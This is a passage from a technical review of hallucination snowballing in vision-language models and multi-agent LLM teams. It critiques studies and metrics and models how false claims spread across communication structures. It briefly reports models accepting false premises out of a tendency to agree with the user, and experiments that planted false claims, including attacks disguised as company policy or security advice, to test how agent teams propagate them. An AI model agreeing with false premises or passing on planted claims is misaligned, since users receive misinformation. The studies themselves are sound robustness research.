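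Yu and colleagues' figures fit the same pattern. The ratio of all other attention to image attention, (1 − Ω)/Ω, is 5.1 at turn 1, 9.1 at turn 10 and 14.9 at turn 20. If it had kept growing at its average rate from turn 1 to turn 10, it would have reached 13.6 at turn 20, giving the image a share of 0.069, close to the measured 0.063. This is a rough check with only three data points, but it suggests that steadily adding text, true or false, would produce nearly the same decline. The pattern across layers doesn't separate the explanations either, because Huang and colleagues also found the dilution most pronounced in intermediate layers.

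A drop of 62 percent is not unusual even within a single response from one model. *IKOD* (2025) compared attention to the image at the start and end of responses from eight models. Attention fell by 26 percent in InstructBLIP and by 53 to 80 percent in the other seven.

It is also unclear how much harm the lower attention does. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, and concluded that vision tokens become increasingly redundant. On that reading, attention falls because the model has already extracted most of the relevant information. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models can focus on the right part of an image in their deep layers and still give a wrong answer. Attention to the image is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a model is using the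 image's content.

### False descriptions in one model's conversation

If length were the main problem, a true description of an image should do about as much harm as a false one. Zhong, Feng and colleagues tested this in an earlier study of conversations with a single model, *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They asked each of 4,973 questions about photographs in two ways. In one version, the model saw only the photograph and the question. In the other, the question followed a detailed description that appeared to come from the model itself and contained a false detail. For example, the description mentioned a skateboarder's red trousers, and the question asked what color the trousers were.

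With the false description, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 15.0 percent. It gave the planted answer to 78 percent of the questions it had answered correctly from the photograph alone. Every open model in the study lost at least 31 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-4V, the only closed model, fell from 60.5 to 52.0 percent and sometimes pointed out the mistake in the description.

ChatGPT had written the descriptions, so the models were reading another model's claims presented as their own. This makes the experiment closer to a chain of two agents than it first appears. In a smaller preliminary study, Zhong and colleagues used the models' own hallucinations. More than 59 percent of the answers matched the hallucination, even though the models had answered the same questions correctly without the hallucination present.

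Zhong and colleagues also replaced the false description with other text. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 89.3 percent of the questions correctly after a true description, well above its score from the photograph alone, and 65.4 percent after an irrelevant exchange. Irrelevant text lowered accuracy by less than 9 points for all but one of the open models. The models evidently relied on the description whether it was right or wrong, and most of the drop in accuracy after a false description came from its content. The descriptions had fewer than 100 words, though, so the comparison can't show how much twenty turns of irrelevant or correct text would reduce accuracy.

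True text can also cause hallucinations when a model is asked to add to it. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) added two sentences about an image to the prompt and asked three models to describe other details. Hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the responses. Cropping the image to about a third of its area had the same effect without added text. Zheng and colleagues attribute both results to the pressure to give a complete answer, which leads a model to invent objects once it runs out of ones it can recognize. In a team, an agent that has to add something new to an already complete description could face the same pressure.

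### Six turns of MM-Snowball

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the conversation to six turns in *MM-Snowball*. They built 4,992 conversations about photographs and tested eleven models on 2,000 of them. The first turn asks about basic content, such as which objects the image shows, and the second asks about finer details and positions. The third assumes something false, for example by asking why an animal is running when there is no such animal in the image. The fourth refers back to the false element with a word like "it", and the fifth asks the model to reason from it. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 judged whether each answer matched the correct one, and its judgments correlated strongly with those of three human experts.

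The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | 1: Objects | 2: Details | 3: False premise | 4: Reference back | 5: Inference | 6: Look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 34.0 | 51.5 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
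| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the text suppresses the visual information without erasing it, since the models recover when told to look again. The recovery does show that the models can still use the image after several misleading turns. But every turn asks a different question, so the scores also reflect how hard the questions are. Six of the seven models in the table did better at the sixth turn than at the first, when most of the misleading text had not yet appeared. Recovery alone can't raise a score above where it started, so the last question was probably easier, or the instruction to look again hinted that something was wrong. Zhong and colleagues found no such benefit. When they told LLaVA-1.5-7B to answer based on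 the image, its accuracy after a false description fell from 15.0 to 13.4 percent. Measuring the effect of a reminder requires asking the same question with and without it.

Jiang and colleagues also tested seven methods for reducing hallucination, including their own, and the best raised the fifth-turn accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 3.15 to only 3.50 percent. One method, MemVR, feeds visual information back into the model when the model is uncertain. This should have helped if the visual signal had become too weak, but accuracy rose only to 3.20 percent. The interventions may not have been strong enough, but the model's errors may also have little to do with a weak visual signal. A question that begins "Since it is red" contains the false premise itself, and a model might accept it out of a tendency to agree with the user.

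### Newer and larger models

Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 lost almost nothing between the first and fifth turns, so vision-language models can avoid severe snowballing. Greater size alone doesn't seem to prevent it. Qwen3-VL-32B did only slightly better at the fifth turn than the 8-billion-parameter version, and Zhong and colleagues had already found little difference between most models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Words or Vision* (2025) found a stronger preference for text over images in open models than in proprietary ones, even when both performed about equally well on standard tests.

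Newer models still have trouble using an image to correct a false statement. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted false statements into the reasoning of ten models, then gave them either a picture or a written description of the same scene. On questions about photographs, nine of the ten recovered more often with the written description, by 35.5 percentage points on average. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 40 percent of the time with the picture and 95 percent with the text. For most of these models, the difficulty lay mainly in checking a statement against an image, since a model that simply stuck to its earlier words would have done badly with the text too.

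Models can also become less accurate over a long output when no one has planted a falsehood. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, write down the coordinates of every point on a chart. On real scatter plots, precision (the share of points that matched a real marker) was 10 to 22 percentage points lower in the last quarter of the output than in the first. The models wrote from left to right, so the right side of the charts might have been harder to read. Goel and colleagues checked this by mirroring a set of synthetic charts. On charts with a single data series, precision for the same points was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when a model wrote them late. Part of the decline may come from the models' own earlier output, since they sometimes copied a previous series instead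 of reading the next one.

A model that sides with the text may still have considered the image. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives to each source. They found that a model can follow the text even while it weights visual evidence more heavily. For example, an agent that chose the unambiguous sentence "revenue was 80 million" over a bar chart could have looked at the bar but been unable to judge its height between two gridlines.

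These studies of newer models all tested one model at a time, so they don't show how attention changes across a team. Yu and colleagues call for tests on larger models, such as those with 72 billion parameters, and on more model families.

### Separating length, content and attention

An experiment could separate the effects of length and content by giving a late agent the same image and question with different messages. The messages could be true, false or irrelevant, each in a short and a long version. If length is the main cause, all the long versions should reduce accuracy by similar amounts. If content matters more, long irrelevant messages should still draw attention away from the image but reduce accuracy only a little, while even a short false message should reduce it a lot.

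This would leave open whether lower attention does any harm of its own. To find out, researchers could raise a late agent's attention to the image to the first agent's level without changing the messages. They could also lower a first agent's attention to the turn-20 level without giving it any messages. If the loss of attention causes snowballing, the first change should repair errors and the second should produce them. If neither change does much, the decline Yu and colleagues measured is probably a side effect.

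*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) provides a more precise target for such an experiment than average attention. It studied how eleven open models decide between an image and their prior expectations. Degrading the object that contradicted the expectation could change a model's decision, while degrading an equally large area elsewhere did not. Evidence about the object reached the answer through a small set of attention heads in the second half of the network. Average attention to the image could stay high or fall sharply regardless of whether these few heads still worked.

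Yu and colleagues' remedy, ViF, changes how late agents distribute their attention, but it also gives them more vision tokens and involves further training. An improvement under ViF therefore isn't enough to show that the loss of attention was the cause.

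## How amplification is defined and measured

Researchers use "amplification" for several changes. In the revenue case, the false figure of 80 million dollars could reach more agents. The agents' messages could contain a growing share of false claims, as the wrong growth rate and the case for the factory join the original figure. Each agent that states the figure might persuade more than one other, so the figure keeps spreading. Or the mistakes could become more serious toward the end of the work. Each change has its own measure, and a team can get worse by one measure while improving by another. Some studies use the word more broadly. Kim and colleagues, for example, apply it to a team's error rate divided by a single agent's, and to the extra computation that coordination failures cause.

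### Coverage

Coverage is the share of agents that have adopted a particular false claim in round t, averaged over repeated runs. Xie and colleagues write it as S(t) in their definition of false consensus. When coverage rises, the claim is spreading.

The same coverage can reflect different amounts of spread in small and large teams. Coverage includes the agent with the planted claim, so it starts at 33 percent in a team of three and at 8 percent in a team of twelve. Xie and colleagues report a final coverage of 100 percent for AutoGen and CAMEL, two software frameworks for building teams of agents. Both teams had three members, so only two other agents had to adopt the claim.

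In the runs with the random codeword, once all five agents had repeated it, Xie and colleagues counted them as infected in every remaining round. This keeps finished runs in the average, but it also prevents the curve from showing a team recovering after full infection.

Coverage tracks a single claim. If the analyst drops the 80 million revenue figure but invents a profit figure, coverage of the revenue claim falls, but the report is no more accurate.

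### The amplification factor

To measure the total amount of hallucination, Jamshidi starts with Hᵢ(t), the share of agent i's atomic claims in round t that are hallucinated. The amplification factor divides the final total by the initial one:

AF = Σ Hᵢ(T) / Σ Hᵢ(1),

where T is the last round and both sums run over all agents. If the agents average 8 percent in round 1 and 12 percent in round 5, the factor is 1.5. Values above 1 mean growth and values below 1 mean decline. In round 1 the agents have not yet read each other's messages, so the factor compares the same agents before and after communication.

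*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio to chains. Because each agent in a chain writes only once, the ratio is the last agent's hallucination score divided by the first agent's. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a ratio of about 0.64.

This version compares different agents, which here were also different models. Average scores by model match those by position to six decimals, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The fall in scores could mean that later agents corrected earlier ones, or that LLaMA's answers score lower than GPT-5.3's whatever its position in the chain. Rotating the order of the models would distinguish the two explanations.

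The share of false claims can also fall while every false claim survives. Suppose the first message contains ten claims, two of them false, and the last message repeats both among twenty claims. The share drops from 20 to 10 percent, and the factor is 0.5. The loss of correct claims complicates measurement further. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive agents and found that 15.2 percent of the transitions were deletions or overcorrections, in which an agent distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, and the hallucination score fell too. Both could fall because the hallucination score depends partly on how closely each claim resembles a list of reference facts, so it is not simply the share of false claims.

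Ratios are unstable when the starting value is small. A rise from 0.5 to 1 percent gives a factor of 2, while a much larger rise from 20 to 30 percent gives 1.5. If the first agent's score is zero, the ratio is undefined, and one of the definitions in *Hallucination Cascade* uses the last agent's score instead. A chain that goes from 0 to 0.3 would then get a factor of 0.3, which looks like a decline. *MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for clinical models that read text and images, leaves cases with zero denominators out of its own ratios. Its averages therefore cover only the cases in which there was something to pass on, so a model that rarely hallucinates but always builds on its mistakes could look worse than one that hallucinates constantly.

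Some of Jamshidi's published factors don't follow from the formula. With one agent compromised from the start, the hallucination rate rose from 0.082 in round 1 to 0.146 in round 5, a ratio of 1.78, but the reported factor is 1.28. Averaging the ratios of many runs, instead of dividing the averages, could explain some of the gap. It can't explain the factor of 0.98 reported for a defended system after a single round, because the first and last rounds are then the same and the ratio has to be 1. The factors may still rank the conditions correctly, but small differences between them deserve little weight.

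Jamshidi also reports "propagation resistance", which is 1 minus the average hallucination rate over all agents and rounds. Despite its name, it doesn't isolate propagation, because six agents that often hallucinate independently can score as badly as six that adopt an error from one of them.

### The reproduction number

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Jamshidi's version adds up the probabilities that agents adopt each other's claims:

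R = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of agents and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that agent i adopts a claim from agent j. In other words, it is the mean summed adoption probability per agent. Jamshidi interprets values above 1 as self-sustaining spread and values below 1 as decline.

The adoption probability comes from another formula,

Pᵢⱼ = σ(β₁cⱼ − β₂Dᵢⱼ + β₃Sᵢⱼ),

where cⱼ is the sender's confidence in the claim, Dᵢⱼ is the disagreement between the two agents, and Sᵢⱼ is the influence that the communication structure gives the sender. The β's are weights, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the claim is true. A team whose members readily accept good corrections could therefore have a high reproduction number too.

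σ never returns exactly 0, so two unconnected agents would get a positive adoption probability unless the researcher sets it to zero. Jamshidi's algorithm calculates probabilities only for existing connections, which suggests that absent ones count as zero. R then equals the average number of senders per agent multiplied by the average adoption probability. If that probability is 0.3, six agents in a ring have R = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and six fully connected agents have R = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The adoption probability is the same in both teams, so the added connections alone push R above 1.

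R therefore tends to rise with density because of how it is defined, although agents that receive many messages may give each one less weight. Jamshidi's results fit this pattern, with a reported R of 0.86 for the ring and 1.13 for the fully connected team. These values work out to average adoption probabilities of 0.43 and 0.23 per connection. On these numbers, a message in the fully connected team was only about half as likely to be adopted as one in the ring, but R was higher because each agent received two and a half times as many messages.

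More messages can give an agent more chances to adopt a false claim, but the sum of the adoption probabilities describes only the beginning of the spread, when a single agent holds the claim. When five neighbors repeat the claim to an agent that has a 0.3 probability of adopting it per message, the sum is 1.5, even though the agent can adopt the claim only once. If the five attempts are independent, the agent's actual probability of adopting the claim is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

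The average can also hide the effect of a hub. In a star of six agents with an adoption probability of 0.5 on every connection in each direction, the ten directed connections give R = 10 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.83, which indicates decline. Yet a claim at the hub is adopted by 2.5 of the five outer agents on average, and these send back an expected 1.25 adoptions in the next round. In this simple model, the claim grows by 25 percent every two rounds, or about 12 percent per round. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of adoption probabilities, 1.12, matches this growth rate. Jamshidi uses that eigenvalue as the formal test of stability and R as an indicator that is easier to interpret, but in structures with hubs one can be above 1 while the other is below it.

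### A ring with both growth and decline

For an undefended ring under attack, Jamshidi reports an amplification factor of 1.18, which indicates that hallucination grew by 18 percent, but a reproduction number of 0.86, which indicates that false claims were dying out.

Both can be right, because the amplification factor includes hallucinations that agents newly invent during the exchange. Jamshidi's model of the whole team has a separate term for them:

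H(t + 1) = P · H(t) + ε(t),

where H(t) lists the agents' hallucination rates, P is the matrix of adoption probabilities, and ε(t) stands for new hallucinations and random variation. In a ring with equal adoption probabilities, multiplying by P reduces the average rate to 86 percent of its previous value. Suppose the rate starts at 10 percent and agents add 2 percentage points of new hallucinations each round. The rate then runs 10.0, 10.6, 11.1, 11.6 and 11.9 percent over five rounds. This gives a factor of 1.19, close to the reported one, even though each individual claim is on its way out.

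Agents may also keep repeating their own claims, which Jamshidi's equation leaves out if the matrix contains only connections between different agents. In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent drops an adopted claim with probability δ per round and otherwise keeps it. Under this rule, when few agents hold the claim, its coverage in the ring would change by a factor of (1 − δ) + 0.86 per round. If δ is 0.5, the factor is 1.36, so the claim spreads even though the reproduction number is below 1. Jamshidi's R covers only one round, but an agent that holds a claim for several rounds has several chances to pass it on. The threshold of 1 is therefore correct only if agents start each round without their old claims.

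If new hallucinations drive the growth, the individual agents need to become more accurate, but if agents are holding on to old false claims, correcting those claims or interrupting the exchange could help more. The two reported numbers are not enough to tell which explanation applies, but counting new and repeated false claims separately in each round could show this.

### The snowballing score

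Yu and colleagues designed a score for image tasks that combines how serious the hallucinations are with how far they have traveled:

HS = (1/N) Σ hᵢ / (1 + exp(D/2 − dᵢ)).

Here hᵢ is the severity of agent i's hallucination, which a judge model rates from 0 to 100. The propagation distance is dᵢ, the total distance is D, and the number of agents is N. The denominator gives each severity a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with distance and equals one half at the midpoint.

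In a chain of five agents, the natural distances are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so D = 4. The weights are then 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The table applies them to several invented sets of severities.

| Severities of agents 1 to 5 | HS |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 32.2 |
| 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | 7.8 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 30.0 |
| 0, 0, 20, 40, 60 | 18.4 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50.0 |

Two extreme hallucinations raise the score about four times as much at the end of the chain as at the beginning. This makes sense if the aim is to penalize errors that reach the final answer and forgive those that later agents correct. But the score doesn't measure growth itself, since a team with a constant severity of 60 gets 30.0, while one whose severity climbs from 0 to 60 gets 18.4.

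Comparisons between structures depend on how researchers count distance, and Yu and colleagues give no rule for it. In a fully connected team of five, researchers could count every other agent as one step from the first. D would then be 1, the first agent's weight 0.38 and everyone else's 0.62. Severities of 100 at the first two agents would give a score of 20.0, compared with 7.8 in the chain. Counting distance by the order in which the agents write would instead give 7.8, the same as the chain. The word "propagation" could also mean that distance starts at the agent that invented the claim. A new hallucination by the last agent would then have a distance of 0 and a low weight.

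The published scores add to the uncertainty. With evenly spaced distances like those in the chain, the weights average one half, so HS can't exceed 50. Yu and colleagues report 47.4 for fully connected teams on HallBench, a set of image questions written by human experts. With such distances, that score requires severities close to 100 from almost every agent, which the judge's instructions reserve for almost entirely fabricated answers. But the same teams scored 53.1 on the benchmark itself, which doesn't fit with so much fabrication. Either the distances were not evenly spaced, or the average covers only the cases with hallucinations.

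### Judge models and claim extraction

GPT-5 assigns the severities in HS after receiving the image, the question, the agent's output and the correct answer. Its instructions tie severity to the main conclusion. Small inaccuracies that leave the conclusion intact get at most 20 points, while a largely incorrect answer gets 61 to 80. In the revenue case, the reader's misread bar might therefore get a lower rating than the adviser's call for a factory, although the adviser didn't misread anything. Severity can rise along a chain simply because later agents draw the conclusions.

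Yu and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings with Gemini 2.5 Pro's on POPE, and more than 94 percent of the differences were below 10 percent. But POPE asks yes-or-no questions, and a judge that has the correct answer can easily tell whether a response to one is wrong. Rating an open-ended explanation is harder. Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence that they are right, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

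The amplification factor depends on how automated tools split messages into claims and check each one. Jamshidi's system extracted 85,022 claims from 31,608 agent outputs. It classified 5,540 of them (6.5 percent) as hallucinated and 2,189 as unverifiable. If unverifiable claims counted as hallucinations, as unsupported claims do under Xie and colleagues' definition, the rate would be 9.1 percent.

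Two human annotators checked 1,000 of the claims, and the automated verifier agreed with them 92.7 percent of the time. Jamshidi reports a recall of 91.4 percent and a false-positive rate of 4.1 percent. When most claims are true, even a few false alarms can distort the measured amplification. If this means that the verifier catches 91.4 percent of hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 4.1 percent of supported ones, it would flag 274 hallucinations and 398 supported claims in a set of 10,000 claims with 300 hallucinations. The measured rate would be 6.7 percent instead of 3 percent. If the number of hallucinations doubled to 600, the measured rate would rise only to 9.3 percent. The amplification factor would be measured as 1.4 instead of 2, because the number of false alarms hardly changes.

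Changing the scoring method can shift a hallucination score almost as much as the effect under study. When Jamshidi and colleagues removed parts of their scoring method one at a time, the final hallucination score rose from 0.272 to as much as 0.338. This increase of 0.066 probably reflects a change in measurement rather than the loss of performance they take it to be, because the scoring doesn't feed back to the agents in the procedure they describe. The average improvement from one agent to the next was only slightly larger, at 0.072.

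Measuring coverage avoids part of this problem when researchers plant a known claim, because they only have to look for that one. They still have to judge whether an agent relies on it without stating it.

### Many agents with one claim, or many claims in one answer

Someone who uses a team's output mostly cares about the final answer, which none of the four measures describes directly. Suppose all six agents on a team adopt the 80 million figure, but the last one writes a recommendation that doesn't depend on revenue. Coverage is 100 percent, but the recommendation is sound. On another team, five agents make no mistakes and the sixth adds five false claims to the final report. Coverage of each claim is only 17 percent, but all five claims reach the reader.

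Several studies measure an error's spread separately from its effect on the final output. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) planted errors in the first agent of a four-agent pipeline. For each run, it recorded which later agent first produced contaminated output, whether any agent did, whether all four did, and whether the final output was contaminated. *MedBench v5* distinguishes an early fabrication from its later use as a premise and from its effect on the final decision. Xie and colleagues report both coverage and the share of tasks whose final product contains the planted error.

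Even these counts are a poor measure of how many errors an answer contains, because a final report with one false claim and a report with ten both count as contaminated. Measuring error growth in the answer itself requires counting its false claims, preferably along with its true claims, so that a shorter report doesn't look more accurate merely because it contains fewer claims.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
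|---|---|---|
| Coverage, S(t) | How many agents hold one particular false claim, and how fast it spreads | Whether other false claims appear, or whether the claim affects the final answer |
| Amplification factor, AF | Whether the share of hallucinated claims is higher at the end than at the start | Whether the change comes from repetition, new errors, deletions or, in a chain, different models |
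| Reproduction number, R | How many adoptions to expect from one agent's claim in one round, early in its spread | Whether total hallucination rises, or whether denser connection makes agents more credulous |
| Snowballing score, HS | Whether severe hallucinations occur late in the exchange | Whether severity has grown, or which structure is worse unless distances are counted comparably |

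## The argument that denser connection spreads false claims

Yu and colleagues expect fully connected teams to suffer most from snowballing because their agents interact most densely. They call this both intuitive and theoretical, but they don't derive it from a model. Xie and colleagues provide a model that treats a false claim much like a contagious disease. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

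1. Every connection that delivers a false claim gives the receiving agent a chance of adopting it.
2. These chances add up, so an agent that gets the claim from several others is more likely to adopt it.
3. An agent that adopts the claim passes it on through its own connections.
4. Agents correct or drop false claims more slowly than they adopt them.
5. Therefore, adding connections makes a false claim spread faster and reach more agents.

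### A contagion model of false claims

Let β be the probability that one message containing the claim causes its reader to adopt it in the next round, and let sⱼ be the probability that agent j holds the claim. Agent j then causes a given reader to adopt it with probability βsⱼ, and fails to do so with probability 1 − βsⱼ. Xie and colleagues assume that messages act independently, so the probability that all the senders fail is the product of these terms. The probability that at least one succeeds is

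f = 1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ),

where j runs over all the agents whose messages the reader receives. If β is 0.3 and the senders certainly hold the claim, one sender gives a 30 percent chance of adoption, two give 51 percent and four give 76 percent. Each further sender adds less than the one before.

Agents can also drop the claim. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding it gives it up in a given round, whether by forgetting it, noticing the error or learning the truth from an outside check. Together, the two processes give

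sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))f.

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that newly adopts it.

When the claim is still rare, 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the chance of adopting it from two senders at once is negligible. The equation then simplifies to

sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β Σ sⱼ(t).

How fast these probabilities grow depends on a property of the graph called the spectral radius, ρ. If every agent has a number and at each step replaces it with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, ρ is the factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run. In a one-way ring, each agent takes its predecessor's number, so the total stays the same and ρ is 1. In a fully connected team of five, each agent adds up four others' numbers, so equal numbers quadruple and ρ is 4. In a two-way star of five, a 1 at the hub becomes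 a 1 at each of the four outer agents, and the hub then adds these up to get 4. The numbers quadruple every two steps, which is equivalent to doubling every step, so ρ is 2.

A rare claim therefore grows by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ per round. It spreads if βρ is greater than δ and dies out if βρ is smaller. The table applies this to five agents with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.15. Its last column shows the solution to the full equation, in which growth slows as fewer agents are left to adopt the claim.

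| Structure | Spectral radius | Early growth factor per round | Long-run share of agents holding the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Two-way star | 2 | 1.05 | about 20% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 1.25 | about 59% |

A claim can therefore die out in one communication structure and persist in another, even when the agents are equally likely to believe it and to recover in both. This is the strongest support for the density argument.

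These figures are averages, and a small team's results can differ from them by chance. In the fully connected team, the first agent has a 10 percent chance of dropping the claim in the first round before any other agent adopts it. In the star, the expected number of agents holding the claim rises from 1 to 1.25 in the first round if the claim starts at the hub, as in the fully connected team, but falls to 0.95 if it starts at an outer agent.

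Even in this model, the spectral radius depends on how connections are arranged, not only on their density. A two-way ring of 101 agents has 101 connected pairs and a spectral radius of 2. A star of 101 agents has 100 connected pairs but a spectral radius of 10, because all its connections meet at the hub. Adding connections never lowers the spectral radius, but rearranging existing ones can raise it more than adding new ones.

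### Adoption rates that fall as connections increase

The comparison in the table holds β fixed while the structure changes, but β was lower in denser structures when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their runs with a planted codeword. It was 0.92 for a one-way chain, 0.67 for a two-way star and 0.37 for a fully connected team. The lower values largely cancel the effect of the added connections. An agent in the chain reads one message and, if it contains the codeword, repeats the codeword with a probability of 92 percent. An agent in the fully connected team reads four messages and, if all four contain the codeword, repeats it with a probability of 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84 percent. The early growth factors are also nearly equal, at 2.34 for the star and 2.46 for the fully connected team, although the star has only four connected pairs and the fully connected team has ten.

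Jamshidi's figures support the same conclusion, since they imply that a message in a fully connected team was about half as likely to be adopted as one in a ring. One plausible reason is that messages compete. A seeded agent in a chain supplies the only message its successor reads, whereas in a fully connected team of five it supplies one of the four messages each other agent reads.

The exact values of β may be unreliable. For each structure, Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, repeated this 20 times, and chose β and δ to match only four points on the average curve. They also started every agent in the model with the same adoption probability, the average measured after the first round. In the chain, this gives every agent some chance of having adopted the codeword at the start, although in the experiment the codeword started at only one position.

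In fits to real attacks, β varied widely even between frameworks with the same type of structure. It was 0.22 in CrewAI and 0.47 in LangGraph, which use a star, and 0.59 in MetaGPT and 0.99 in LangChain, which use a chain. The typical gap between the fitted and observed curves was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points in the codeword runs. How a framework routes and words its messages may therefore matter as much as which agents it connects.

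The agents also affect β, as Jamshidi's adoption formula allows. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a study of persuasion between agents, found that explicit reasoning made agents more persuasive and harder to persuade. Agents also tended to find longer messages more convincing, even those with little substance. A single β for the whole team averages over these differences.

### Repeated messages and silent adoption

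The product formula also requires each message to be a separate attempt at persuasion, but several messages may be copies of one. Suppose two senders each have a 50 percent chance of holding the claim, and β is 0.3. If the senders' beliefs and the messages' effects are independent, the reader has a 28 percent chance of adopting the claim. If the senders always hold the claim together, the chance falls to 26 percent. If the second message also has no effect on a reader that resisted the first, it falls to 15 percent. Agents in dense teams read each other's messages, so this dependence is probably strongest where the model predicts the most spread.

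Dependence can also have the opposite effect if agents tend to resist a single dissenter but give in to a unanimous group. In that case, the model will overestimate how easily a claim gets started and underestimate how hard it is to remove once most agents hold it. A fully connected team might stop a claim from one agent but adopt a claim that three agents made independently.

Even an agent that adopts a claim may not pass it on. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, about a third of the planted figures had disappeared by the time the Writer finished. *Reasoning or Rambling?* found that agents in the middle of a chain could strengthen or weaken a persuasive message, depending on how subjective the task was and whether they reasoned explicitly. β may therefore vary among the agents a claim passes through.

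Agents can also change their beliefs without showing it in their messages. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found many such changes in groups of 18 to 42 agents arranged like real Twitter networks. The number of agents a persuader could reach did not fully explain the changes, because exposure through other agents also mattered. However, density did not vary independently of features such as clustering across the five networks, so the study can't isolate the effect of density.

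### Connections that carry corrections

The contagion model assumes that connections spread false claims but not corrections, so an agent's recovery rate δ is the same whether it reads one other agent or twenty. The density argument depends heavily on this assumption, which is easy to relax.

Suppose each sender that rejects the claim has a probability γ of persuading a reader to drop it. In a fully connected team, all four other agents reject the claim at the start, so with δ = 0.15, the agent that holds it keeps it with probability 0.85 × (1 − γ)⁴. If γ is 0.1, the same as β, the team's growth factor falls from 1.25 to 0.96 and the claim dies out, though more slowly than in a one-way ring, where the factor is 0.87. If γ is 0.2, the factor is 0.75 in the fully connected team and 0.78 in the ring, so the denser team gets rid of the claim faster. Whether density helps or harms in this extended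 model depends mainly on whether false claims or corrections are more persuasive.

Xie and colleagues' fitted recovery rates can't settle that question. In the codeword runs, δ was at most 0.025, but a random codeword is neither true nor false, so agents had no reason to correct it. In the runs with real attacks, δ was also close to zero, but some attackers had disguised the claims as company policy or urgent security advice. A δ near zero also puts almost any structure with a cycle above the threshold, because βρ then exceeds δ, so density would affect how fast the claim spreads but have little effect on whether it spreads.

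The agents also need something to correct the claim with, such as the chart in the revenue case. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) reports that more models reached the truth when they could exchange longer messages, although the gains diminished as the messages grew. More models also reached the truth when a stronger model held a better-connected position. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends dense connections around accurate agents and sparse ones around error-prone agents. This requires knowing in advance which agents are accurate.

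### Dense graphs without cycles

A more basic limitation of the threshold is that the spectral radius of any graph without cycles is zero, no matter how many connections it has. Every path in such a graph eventually reaches an agent that nobody reads, so repeatedly multiplying by the adjacency matrix eventually gives zero. The early growth factor is therefore 1 − δ, which can't exceed 1.

A false claim can still reach every agent. Xie and colleagues' one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero and a growth factor of 0.995, yet the codeword reached 92 percent of its agents. The threshold describes growth that could continue indefinitely, but a claim can reach the end of a five-agent chain in only four steps.

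Yu and colleagues' agents run in the order of a directed acyclic graph. Any such graph has a spectral radius of zero, so the threshold can't explain why their fully connected structure had the worst snowballing. The number of paths might explain it. Suppose five agents each write once, the first one holds a false claim, β is 0.3 and no agent drops the claim. In a chain, the claim must spread four times in a row to reach the last agent, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. If every agent instead reads all the earlier ones, eight paths lead from the first agent to the last, and the last agent has about a 50 percent chance of adopting the claim. Each additional agent doubles the number of paths in the dense graph, while the chain still has only one.

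Dense teams could also hallucinate more because they take more turns, even if no agent passes on an error. Yu and colleagues' design adds a critic for every connection, so dense teams take more turns and produce more text, which may by itself draw late agents' attention away from the image. To separate this effect from the spread of errors, researchers could give dense and sparse teams the same number of turns and the same amount of text, and vary only which earlier messages each agent reads.

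### Persuasion bias

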